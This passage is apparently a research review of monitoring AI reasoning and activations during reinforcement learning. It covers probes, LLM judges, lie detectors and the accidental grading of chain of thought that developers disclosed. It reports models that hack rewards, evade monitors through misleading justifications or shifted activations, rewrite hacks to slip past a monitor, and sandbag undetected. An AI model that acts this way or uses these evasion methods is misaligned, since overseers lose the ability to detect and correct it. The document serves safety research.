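| Monitor model | AUC of its own verdict | AUC of a probe on its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | 0.98 |

When the smaller model was given only the actions, its probe reached 0.78, so much of the probe's advantage came from the reasoning meant to look innocent. That reasoning evidently still differed in some way between hacks and honest solutions. *A False Average* does not establish whether the monitors had detected the hacks internally and then cleared them. If they had, a better way of reading out a small monitor's verdict could help more than using a larger monitor.

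### Training that leaves reasoning readable

Evidence from larger models is more reassuring. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues compared frontier models and found most of them fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and more reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scales they examined. Their tests also identified simple models that researchers had deliberately trained to obfuscate, so the good results aren't simply due to tests that can't detect obfuscation.

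OpenAI has also measured controllability, which is how well a model can shape its own chain of thought when told to. Controllability rose somewhat with model size but fell with longer reasoning and more training. One 7-billion-parameter model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning in mathematics. A model with little control over its reasoning would struggle to evade a monitor on purpose. But the policy that Baker and colleagues penalized did not need this control, because the training updates themselves made the incriminating reasoning less likely.

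Some studies find that ordinary training improves monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined gains in monitorability early in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The gains depended strongly on the training data, particularly its diversity and whether it included instruction-following examples. Better reasoning performance did not bring better monitorability. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and closer attention to the prompt, rather than to answers depending more on the written reasoning.

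That last point allows for the failure Yan and Hewitt observed, since a policy that attends closely to its prompt will reason about the instructions even when its reward favours something else. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding answers alone doesn't ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or lets a reader verify it. Adding rewards for both properties improved them and preserved accuracy.

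The frontier results and the small experiments are therefore compatible. Training mostly leaves reasoning readable when hard tasks require it and nothing rewards hiding it. The experiments in which reasoning became uninformative used easy cheats, penalties on what the policy wrote, or rewards that contradicted the prompt. Frontier developers can still unintentionally pressure a model to hide its reasoning, and some have graded reasoning by accident.

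### Training for monitorability

Training can presumably make reasoning more informative as well as less. Yan and Hewitt propose a method that doesn't require knowing the hack in advance. During a first training run, the developer saves outputs and their rewards on a fixed set of 50 prompts. A language model then uses the five prompts whose rewards varied most to generate eight descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer keeps the description that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt.

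A second run starts from the original model. Half of the samples for each prompt are generated with the description, but the update treats them as if they had been generated without it, so the policy learns to write about the real reward even without the description. One description for the coding task stated that the reward was effectively the reverse of the instructions, and the trained policies wrote in their reasoning that they needed to produce a buggy solution.

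The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85% on average. The monitoring score in the table below rises when the monitor catches hacks and falls when it flags other outputs. Each figure is an average over the three models.

| Task | Hack rate, ordinary training | Hack rate, with descriptions | Monitoring score, ordinary training | Monitoring score, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the word limit | 100% | 78% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
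| Favouring Gemini's response | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Failing some of the tests | 62% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The policies mostly continued to hack, so the benefit is that the developer learns which reward to repair. The score rose less than recall partly because of false alarms. In coding, some of these were attempted hacks that failed every test and so earned no reward. The monitor was arguably right to flag them. In the comparison task, however, the monitor also flagged policies trained on the correct reward, whose reasoning now described that reward in suspicious-sounding terms.

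Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to disclose how added information influenced their answers. They built pairs of prompts that differed only by an addition, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. In two of their methods, a copy of the original model with extra guidance demonstrated or scored clear reasoning for the policy to imitate. A third used reinforcement learning, with a 122-billion-parameter model judging whether the answer matched what the addition pushed for and whether the reasoning gave the addition as the cause.

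| | Reasoning cites the addition | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the addition | +4 | −2 |
| Answer does not | −2 | 0 |

Measuring success is difficult because a policy might have given the same answer without the addition. Let $t$ be the share of answers following the addition in which the monitor detects its influence. Let $R$ be $(p_1-p_0)/p_1$, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the rates of such answers with and without the addition. The monitor's recall on answers that the addition really caused, $r_c$, then satisfies

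$$\max\left\{0,\frac{t+R-1}{R}\right\}\le r_c\le\min\left\{1,\frac{t}{R}\right\}$$

If the addition raises the rate of an answer from 20% to 50%, $R$ is 0.6. A monitor that flags 70% of these answers as influenced could then have a true recall from 50% to 100%. Earlier work, including Yan and Hewitt's, scores monitors by the upper limit of this range. The two limits are equal when the behaviour never occurs without the intervention, as in Yan and Hewitt's length and comparison tasks.

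Fu and colleagues trained three models with each method and evaluated them with three monitors. Scores based on the upper limit improved in all 27 combinations, and scores based on the lower limit improved in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points on a scale of 100. In one example, a model had to advertise a privacy app that secretly collected data. Before training, the model rejected the deception in its reasoning but promoted privacy in its answer. The monitors detected the influence of the sales incentive in 1 of 12 judgements before training, and in all 12 after training with any of the methods.

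The reinforcement learning method again makes the reward depend on a judge of the reasoning, so a policy could in principle learn to satisfy that judge without becoming more transparent. The gains under three other monitors make this less likely. The method might also make policies more willing to deceive openly, because the reward is highest when the policy follows the addition and admits doing so, even where the addition encourages deception.

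*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses training that aims to preserve information about the output in general, rather than to disclose a particular behaviour. The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It improved the prediction of safety-relevant behaviour on three benchmarks, by both text-reading monitors and activation probes.

Fu and colleagues did not test their policies under instructions to conceal the influence or evade a monitor. Penalizing the disclosures would restore the policy's incentive to leave them out, so more monitorable reasoning is most useful when developers use the monitor's findings to correct the reward rather than lower it.

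## Experiments with probes and judges that passed tests before training

A developer usually tests a monitor on a fixed set of transcripts before using it. If the monitor's score then becomes part of the reward, the test is useful only if it predicts how well the monitor will judge what the policy writes later. Wong and colleagues found that such tests predict this poorly. They trained Qwen3-4B with penalties from monitors that had done reasonably well in tests before training, and most runs still ended in reward hacking.

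Most of the monitors in these experiments were not distilled from a stronger model, so a policy that exploited them was exploiting their errors rather than their disagreements with a stronger model. A distilled monitor could fail in the same way because its errors are also consistent.

### Three loopholes and two monitors

The policy wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors could judge only its answers or its activations on those answers. The policy learned to exploit each loophole during training, without prompts or examples that encouraged this.

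| Task | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 points if the code passes the tests, 0.5 if it compiles | The code can redefine the function that runs the tests |
| Medical questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Half of the patients suggest a wrong diagnosis |
| Short biographies | Points for detail, correctness and quality | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

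Each setup ran with ten seeds, which set the problem order and other random choices. A coding run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct solutions, or if the share of correct solutions fell below half its starting level. Without a monitor, all ten coding runs counted as hacking.

The judge was the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and the probe had been trained to detect deception on datasets unrelated to the programming task. On held-out coding transcripts, the judge was right 86% of the time and the probe 76%. During training, each flag subtracted 3 points from the policy's reward, the same amount that passing the tests added. The policy still hacked in most runs. Policies trained against the judge ended up only slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained against the probe ended up slightly worse.

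For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly reversing the true label in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, so the errors had no pattern to exploit. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher test accuracy, and the policies they supervised were at least as good at programming.

### The accuracy at which honesty pays

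The coding rewards show how accurate a monitor must be before honest attempts pay better than hacks. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before any penalty. When hacking took off, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. Against a monitor that is right in 90% of cases, the average rewards are

$$\text{hack: } 3.5-0.9\times 3=0.8 \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5+0.35\times 3-0.1\times 3=1.25$$

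These two figures come from Wong and colleagues. The break-even point is simple arithmetic from the same numbers. If the monitor's accuracy is $a$, the two rewards are equal when

$$3.5-3a=0.5+1.05-3(1-a)$$

which gives $a=0.825$, or about 83%. At 70% accuracy, a hack earns 1.4 points and an honest attempt 0.65.

Real monitors have different error rates on hacks and honest attempts, so the condition is more useful in a general form. Let $r$ be the monitor's recall, $f$ its false-positive rate, $s$ the success rate of honest attempts, and $w$ the penalty as a multiple of the 3-point reward. Honest attempts pay better on average when

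$$w(r-f)>1-s$$

With $s$ at 35% and $w$ at 1, recall must exceed the false-positive rate by at least 0.65.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Judge | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Probe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The judge was just short of the break-even point and the probe far short of it even before the policy had learned to evade either, so part of their failure can be explained without evasion. But the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy started with a difference no larger than either of theirs and did at least as well. Its error rates stayed the same throughout training, while the real monitors became less accurate as the policy changed.

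The condition also helps explain why weak penalties failed. At half the normal penalty, the difference would have to exceed 1.3, which is impossible. Even with a perfect monitor, a hack would still earn 2 points and an honest attempt only 1.55. In the experiments, small or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking at all, and the policy could keep hacking without evading the monitor.

Easier problems raise $s$ and so lower the accuracy a monitor needs. They also helped without a monitor, as only 60% of the unmonitored runs hacked when the policy could already solve 49% of the training problems instead of 20%. Across monitored and unmonitored runs, hacking began about 70 steps later on the easy problems. Doubling the length of training barely changed the results, which suggests that the easy problems prevented some hacking rather than just delaying it.

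### Changes inside the policy

A policy can evade a probe by writing text that the probe already misjudges, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. It can also change its activations so that the same text gets a lower score, which they call representation evasion. To separate the two, they ran the trained policy's outputs through both the trained policy and the original model and compared the probe's scores. A lower score on the trained policy's activations indicates that its representations have shifted.

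In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and the activations shifted only after hacking had become common. A developer who examined only the finished policy could easily get this order wrong. The average shift was −0.24 on the probe's scale from 0 to 1. The policy received only a penalty in its reward, with no direct information about how the probe worked, yet the shift was concentrated at the layer the probe read. There was a smaller shift at a nearby layer and none at a much earlier one.

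A probe trained on the actual hack did better. The researchers built it from the outputs of three earlier unmonitored runs, and it was 94% accurate on held-out transcripts. When they repeated those three runs with the probe's penalty, the policy did not hack and its activations did not shift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations shifted by −0.32. This method would rarely be practical for a developer, because it requires running the training once just to build a probe for the repeat run.

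In one run, the general deception probe became a worse monitor even though the policy never hacked. The researchers had set the probe to be very sensitive, and at the start it flagged about 60% of outputs, all of them false alarms. By the end, the policy's activations had shifted so far that the probe flagged almost nothing. Its recall on a standard set of hacks had fallen from 89% to 48%, so if the policy had started hacking later, the probe would probably have missed about half of the hacks.

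### Stronger judges lose less accuracy

The policies that evaded the judge surrounded their hacks with explanations and harmless-looking justifications. Without a monitor, 5% of hacks had an explanation after the code, compared with 29% with the judge. The judge's prompt already included an instruction not to treat comments and explanations as faithful accounts of the code. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains the loss of accuracy.

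Wong and colleagues also tested three other large judges. All four, including the original, performed similarly before training, but the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training. GLM 5.1 had the lowest accuracy before training, at 85.2%, compared with 85.7% for the original judge. Yet policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, while those trained against the original judge solved 12.7%. Letting the judges reason before scoring improved the original judge but made GLM 5.1 worse.

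A policy that learned to evade one judge also misled others. In three runs against the original judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in those runs, fell by 30% to 34%. A held-out monitor or stronger teacher used to check a student's verdicts may therefore share the student's weaknesses. Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might avoid the problem.

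### Penalizing outputs or dropping them

Larger penalties discourage hacking but also increase what the policy gains by evading the monitor. Wong and colleagues measured a monitor's influence by dividing its average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps. Greater influence correlated with fewer hacking runs (−0.65) and, for probes, more weakly with larger shifts away from the probe (−0.24).

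The highest-pressure setup used a penalty proportional to the probe's score, weighted at twice the normal level. In 40% of these runs, the policy stopped trying to solve the problems and mostly wrote trivial programs. When the monitor penalizes nearly every serious attempt, a trivial program with no penalty can earn the highest reward for that problem, and the training update then makes it more likely. Only 12 of the project's 670 runs collapsed, and not all of them because of a monitor.

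Screening drops flagged outputs from the update instead of penalizing them, so it puts less pressure on the policy to evade the monitor. With probe monitors, screening eliminated the shift in activations, but policies still hacked by producing outputs that the probe had misjudged from the start. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

Even when the researchers used perfect labels to screen every true hack out of training, 4 of 10 runs learned to hack. They counted an output as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution was incorrect. Correct solutions that replaced the tests stayed in the training data and earned full reward. Failed attempts to replace the tests also stayed, but earned less. The policy could learn to replace tests from these outputs, and later hacks were not penalized. A distilled monitor could cause the same problem if it accurately copies a teacher whose definition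 of misbehaviour is too narrow.

### Results of the improved designs

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, used a stronger judge, and switched the probes from penalties to screening. The table shows the change in hacking rate, in percentage points, relative to policies trained without a monitor.

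| Task and monitor | Original design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | No reduction | −22.4 |
| Medical questions, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 |

On the medical task, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of policies trained without the loophole. The probe did this even though it was a poor classifier, flagging 75% of hacks but also 48% of other answers at its new threshold. Discarding so many acceptable answers lowered performance by only 1.2 percentage points.

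The biography probe stayed weak, catching only about 30% of the invented biographies that emerged during training, compared with 68% of those in its test set. Policies trained with it wrote almost as many unsupported claims as unmonitored ones and had the same correctness score, 0.11. The score was 0.32 for policies trained with the improved judge and 0.49 for those trained without the loophole. Easier biographies and screening made the probe's results slightly worse, so these measures don't help in every setting.

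The researchers used labelled examples of the hacks to set some of the thresholds. A developer facing an unknown hack wouldn't have such examples, but could instead adjust the threshold using false alarms from the first few training steps. All the experiments used one small policy and loopholes that a program or another model could check, so production training may be harder to monitor.

### Low scores with very different behaviour

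*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* examines whether a monitor's score during training shows if the intervention is working. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote its reasoning and then a short program. It could see one test and earned the reward by passing it. The easiest hack was a program that only output that test's expected answer. Two hidden tests per problem identified the hacks.

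The researchers required each monitor to reach an AUC of at least 0.65 in an offline test on 128 hacks and 128 programs that passed the hidden tests. A prompted judge failed with 0.505, barely better than guessing. Three monitors passed, and the researchers trained policies against each with three seeds.

One of the three was an activation probe, fitted to examples of this particular hack. The other two measured how early the policy settled on an answer. They cut the reasoning short, had the policy answer immediately several times, and counted how often those answers matched its final one. A policy that will simply write down the expected output can do so from the start, whereas a real solution may take more reasoning. One version cut the reasoning at five points, and the other used less compute by cutting it only a quarter of the way through.

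| Monitor | AUC in the offline test | Typical score at the end of training | Hacking share in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.78 | About 0.000000001 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Early answers, five cuts | 0.75 | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early answers, one cut | 0.73 | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |
| None | – | – | 98% |

Typical scores were thus near zero in runs whose hacking shares ranged from 9% to 97%. The average scores were no more informative. With one cut, the run that hacked most averaged 0.02, while the two that hacked least averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

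The probe failed because it read the activations at a different position in training than in the offline test. In the test, it read them at the end of the program. During training, the software first added an exchange in which the policy stated that it had answered truthfully, and the probe read the activations after that exchange. Its score was near zero from the first recorded step, so these runs were close to having no monitor. When the researchers later applied the probe to the finished policies at the original position, its average scores were between 0.58 and 0.68. The failure therefore provides no evidence about how a correctly placed probe would do, but it shows how a monitor can pass its test and then do nothing in training.

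The other two monitors worked as designed, but policies learned to get low scores from them while still using the hack. The policies opened with generic planning text, which delayed the answer until after the early cuts. Low scores were easy to reach because the reward penalized only outputs that settled on an answer earlier than average for the same problem, so a policy that always delayed its answer received no penalty. With a different penalty, low scores might be harder to reach and more informative.

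Three seeds show that the same low score can accompany very different behaviour, but they are too few to show how often each outcome occurs. Even if one monitor had failed in all three runs and another in none, the difference would not have been statistically significant ($p=0.1$). Training also stopped after 120 steps. In one run the policy didn't turn mainly to hacking until step 96, so the runs with little hacking might have changed later. All the runs used a very weak KL penalty, and earlier experiments had commonly found hacking and evasion in that setting.

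### A distilled probe on a frozen model

The results are better in a study where the probes were distilled. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, to correct its own false claims. The teacher, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked claims with web searches and labelled the policy's attempts to correct or retract them. Small probes then learned to predict those labels from activations.

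One pair of probes located factual claims in the policy's text and estimated which were false. The policy then kept, retracted or corrected each suspicious claim. A second pair of probes scored the retractions and corrections, and those scores were the main part of the reward. The researchers estimated that using Gemini for the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800.

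The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as the copy processed the policy's text. Because training did not change the copy, the policy could change a probe's score only by changing what it wrote. This ruled out representation evasion but not semantic evasion.

The researchers found no sign of evasion in 360 steps of training. As training went on, Gemini judged more of the policy's corrections and retractions successful. The share of false claims in the policy's ordinary answers fell by 10%, and the number of claims hardly changed, so the policy was not just claiming less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time, which suggests their quality had not suffered. With the full system, which inserted the corrections into the text and chose the best of 32, false claims fell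 by 58%.

The reward probes also worked equally well on the trained policy's own activations, although training had used only the frozen copy's. A developer could therefore use the probes after training without running a second model.

Gemini supplied both the training labels and most of the evaluation, so the main results would have looked equally good if the policy had learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues did audit some labels by hand. The reward also included checks that corrections were readable and relevant, which limited the ways a policy could game the probes. Making good corrections was apparently easier than fooling the probes in this case, but the researchers acknowledge that evasion might still appear with more optimization.

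### When lie detectors lead to honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, also ran a detector on the frozen original model's activations, but some of their policies still learned to lie without triggering it. They trained the detector, a simple probe, on the true labels of 5% of their roughly 65,000 examples. Each example had some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one.

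The experiment simulates cheap human labellers who prefer lies they don't recognize. The detector checks each answer, and an expert reviews the ones it flags. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These values determine how likely the labellers are to prefer one answer to another, and a reward model learns from their choices. The policy trains against the reward model, so it never receives the detector's score directly. In this respect the reward model resembles a distilled student, although its labels combine the detector's verdicts with expert corrections.

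If a policy lies without knowing which lies the detector will miss, a lie scores $2-3t$ points on average, where $t$ is the detector's recall. An honest answer scores 1 point, so honesty should score higher once recall exceeds one third. But policies trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lied in more than 85% of answers whenever recall was below roughly 70%. They had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed. With 95% recall, a policy lied in only 8% of its answers.

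The reward model may explain part of this. When the detector misses few lies, the reward model has few examples from which to learn what the missed lies have in common. A more informative type of reward model produced deceptive policies at higher levels of recall, where the standard type still produced honest ones. Larger reward models may also learn from fewer examples, in which case developers would need more accurate detectors. However, lies were slightly easier to detect in larger policies, and experiments with policies of 1 to 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

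Direct preference optimization (DPO) also made honesty more likely. It trains a policy on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers instead of its own attempts. Policies trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic levels of recall, because they had little chance to try different lies and learn which ones were rewarded. DPO often produces less capable policies than reinforcement learning, so using it to prevent lying may make the policy less capable.

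The other was a stronger KL penalty relative to a mostly honest starting model. With recall around 70%, weak penalties led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while strong ones brought lying close to zero. In the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, a KL penalty did no better than early stopping. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models would accept such a strong penalty, since recent methods for training reasoning models use weaker ones.

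Cundy and Gleave also tried removing the expert and treating every flag as a lie. In a typical setup, this would save 48,600 expert reviews. Results were similar when recall was between 50% and 90%. Above 90%, the detector also flagged many truthful answers, and lying increased again. The false alarms may have given the reward model more information about what the detector responded to. The researchers call these results preliminary.

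Evasive answers could sometimes be distinguished from honest ones by their scores. One GRPO policy, trained with a detector that had 57% recall, lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all of these lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored much higher than truthful answers. Lowering the threshold after training would have caught many of the lies but would also have caused more false alarms.

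## What developers have reported from their own training runs

Developers of the largest models generally try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, so most of what they have published about training on it comes from accidents they discovered later. Their reports usually lack a control, such as a second copy of the model trained identically except for the accident. None of the reports describes the scoring models as distilled.

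### Graders that read the reasoning

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for some of its released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. A grader is an LLM judge whose score feeds into the reward. A grader that sees the reasoning can give a good answer a lower score because of a worrying thought. OpenAI found the problem by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect this kind of exposure automatically. In GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

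OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, a safety research organization, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review describes two main tests. In the first, OpenAI checked whether the reasoning affected the grader's scores and found no effect that was easy to measure. In the second, it tracked the policy's monitorability score through the affected training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. This rerun is the closest thing to a control in these disclosures. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

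### What the monitorability score measures

The score comes from a set of 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which OpenAI introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) divides them into three types. Intervention evaluations change the policy's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the policy's behaviour changed. Process evaluations use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the policy took. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict a fact about the output that can be checked reliably, such as whether the policy hacked the reward.

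The measure, called g-mean², multiplies the monitor's recall by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = r\,(1-f)$$

where $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. A monitor with 90% recall and 10% false positives scores 0.81, and one that flags everything scores 0. For interventions, the recall term also allows for behaviour that would have occurred without the change.

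A monitoring score depends on both the monitor and the policy. OpenAI found that larger and more capable monitors generally did better on the same policy, so a small student could do worse than a published score suggests. When the monitor stays the same, a falling score points to a change in the policy. Over two frontier training runs, OpenAI saw average scores rise in the early steps and then change little. But on some tasks that the policies could do with less reasoning, their reasoning became shorter and harder to monitor during training.

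Another apparent decline in monitorability, late in one frontier run, turned out to be noise. It appeared in an evaluation of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced it to the choice of problems. They collected 30 answers to each problem with the intervention and 30 without it, and kept the problem if the target behaviour was more frequent with the intervention. If the intervention has no real effect, about half of the problems still pass this test by chance, and they contain no effect for the monitor to detect.

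The corrected method uses 18 of each 30 answers to decide whether the effect is large enough to trust, and the other 12 to compute the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, too few for OpenAI to report a score. The correction removes the evidence of a decline but doesn't show that monitorability held up. The policy had almost stopped sandbagging, which left little to monitor, and OpenAI expects this problem to grow as models misbehave less often in tests.

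### How a rare effect could escape the tests

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimated that the tests removed 80% of the extra concern that the exposure alone would have raised about deploying the models. The tests rule out a large, easily measured effect, which had been plausible beforehand, but they could have missed a weak effect on something the policy rarely writes.

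Suppose the policy mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scores, and the grader lowers the reward only in those cases. The penalty then applies to

$$0.1\%\times 1.5\% = 0.0015\%$$

of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review prints a figure ten times as large.) The policy could learn to stop mentioning these goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change.

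OpenAI's test of the grader was too coarse to rule out a small effect of the reasoning on its verdicts. Graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. The reviewer considers it plausible that a small prompt change alters 3% of verdicts, in which case the test would miss an effect of the reasoning on 1% of them. One percent of the affected 1.5% of training is 0.015% of the whole run, or 1.5 billion tokens if the run had ten trillion, which is the reviewer's guess. The reviewer thinks this could be more training than in almost any study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. The comparison assumes that a weak influence on many trajectories changes the policy as much as a strong influence on proportionally fewer.

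OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. In all but one, the pressure affected more samples than in any of the released models, and the properties under study, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, did not change. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties, but rare admissions of bad intentions might disappear at a different speed.

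Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 3% that the exposure taught the models to leave misaligned goals or other concerning things out of their reasoning. Even then, a monitor would probably catch harmful actions, because the policy would still write about them while planning them. The monitor would mainly lose evidence about the policy's goals, and later models trained on the policy's outputs might learn the same omission. The review's favourable verdict also depends on trusting OpenAI, which withheld commercially sensitive details such as the scale of its training. The published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting.

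### Repeated exposure at Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a similar error in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, reward code could read the chain of thought. This code sometimes included preference models, which score how good an answer is. The affected tasks involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly changed the model's reasoning. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic did not give a percentage for either model.

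The company claimed only that the model doesn't reliably hide step-by-step reasoning that it carries out in the text, and argued that its safety case did not need the reasoning to be complete. Replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase did not lower its performance, which suggests that the exact wording carried no hidden information. That test covers only mathematics, and it can't detect reasoning that the model never writes down.

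Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* blames the error on Anthropic's procedures. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training, and Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been open to oversight because Anthropic's priorities were unclear. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the Opus 4.6 error. It acknowledges that Anthropic relied little on chain-of-thought monitoring and probably took more care with the central parts of its safety plan. It also praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI's later disclosure contradicted this.

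The article suggests that someone could have found the main error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of the inputs contained reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one would be

$$1-0.92^{100}\approx 99.98\%$$

A leak affecting 0.01% of inputs would appear in only about 1% of such audits. For smaller leaks, the article proposes changing only the reasoning in sampled trajectories and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks, though it says this involves speculation about how Anthropic works.

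More leaks emerged later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August report, which gives new estimates of the share of exposed episodes used in training.

| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

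Mowshowitz describes these figures as lower bounds. The figure for Mythos Preview is below the earlier 8%, perhaps because it counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. Anthropic also admits in the August report that it more than once believed it had removed almost all the leaks and then found others.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes that the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability. The evidence was the model's result on SHADE-Arena, an evaluation in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. Anthropic's conclusion is more serious than the one OpenAI reached about its own leak, but the two cases differ in the share of training affected, the graders and the evaluations, so they don't show how much exposure a model can tolerate. A poor result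 on SHADE-Arena also doesn't separate the effect of the leak from other changes between models.

### A deliberate search against Anthropic's monitor

Anthropic also tested whether a model could evade the monitor that watches its training. For about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, a key component of that monitor detected the hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. Anthropic then took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect.

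When the model had one attempt at rewriting, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. In a second version, the model had up to ten rounds, with five variants in each, and saw the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the hacks then fell below the threshold.

Anthropic calls this second version of the test unrealistically adversarial because the company doesn't train against the monitor. If the monitor were part of the reward, the test would be closer to real training. A policy in training doesn't normally read the monitor's reasoning, but it makes far more than 50 attempts, and each update reinforces the ones the monitor misses. However, the test measures a search over transcripts, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the same rewrites.

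The monitor also failed to reliably catch a hack in which the policy states a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it. If the monitor also accepted the answer because it was stated confidently, it made the same error as the grader.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. Astra could sandbag undetected when told to, and it evaded OpenAI's internal monitors in some sabotage tasks.

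*Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Astra's system card, the safety report released with the model. Controllability, the model's ability to shape its reasoning on request, rose sharply. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. When told that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it while doing something bad.

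OpenAI tested monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Its production monitor sees both, and OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said that such monitors still worked reliably in practice. They also caught every attempt to solve a hidden mathematics problem during another task. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra can't conceal reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. Mowshowitz objects that a model can write down useful but innocent-looking notes for a harmful task and leave out only the incriminating part.

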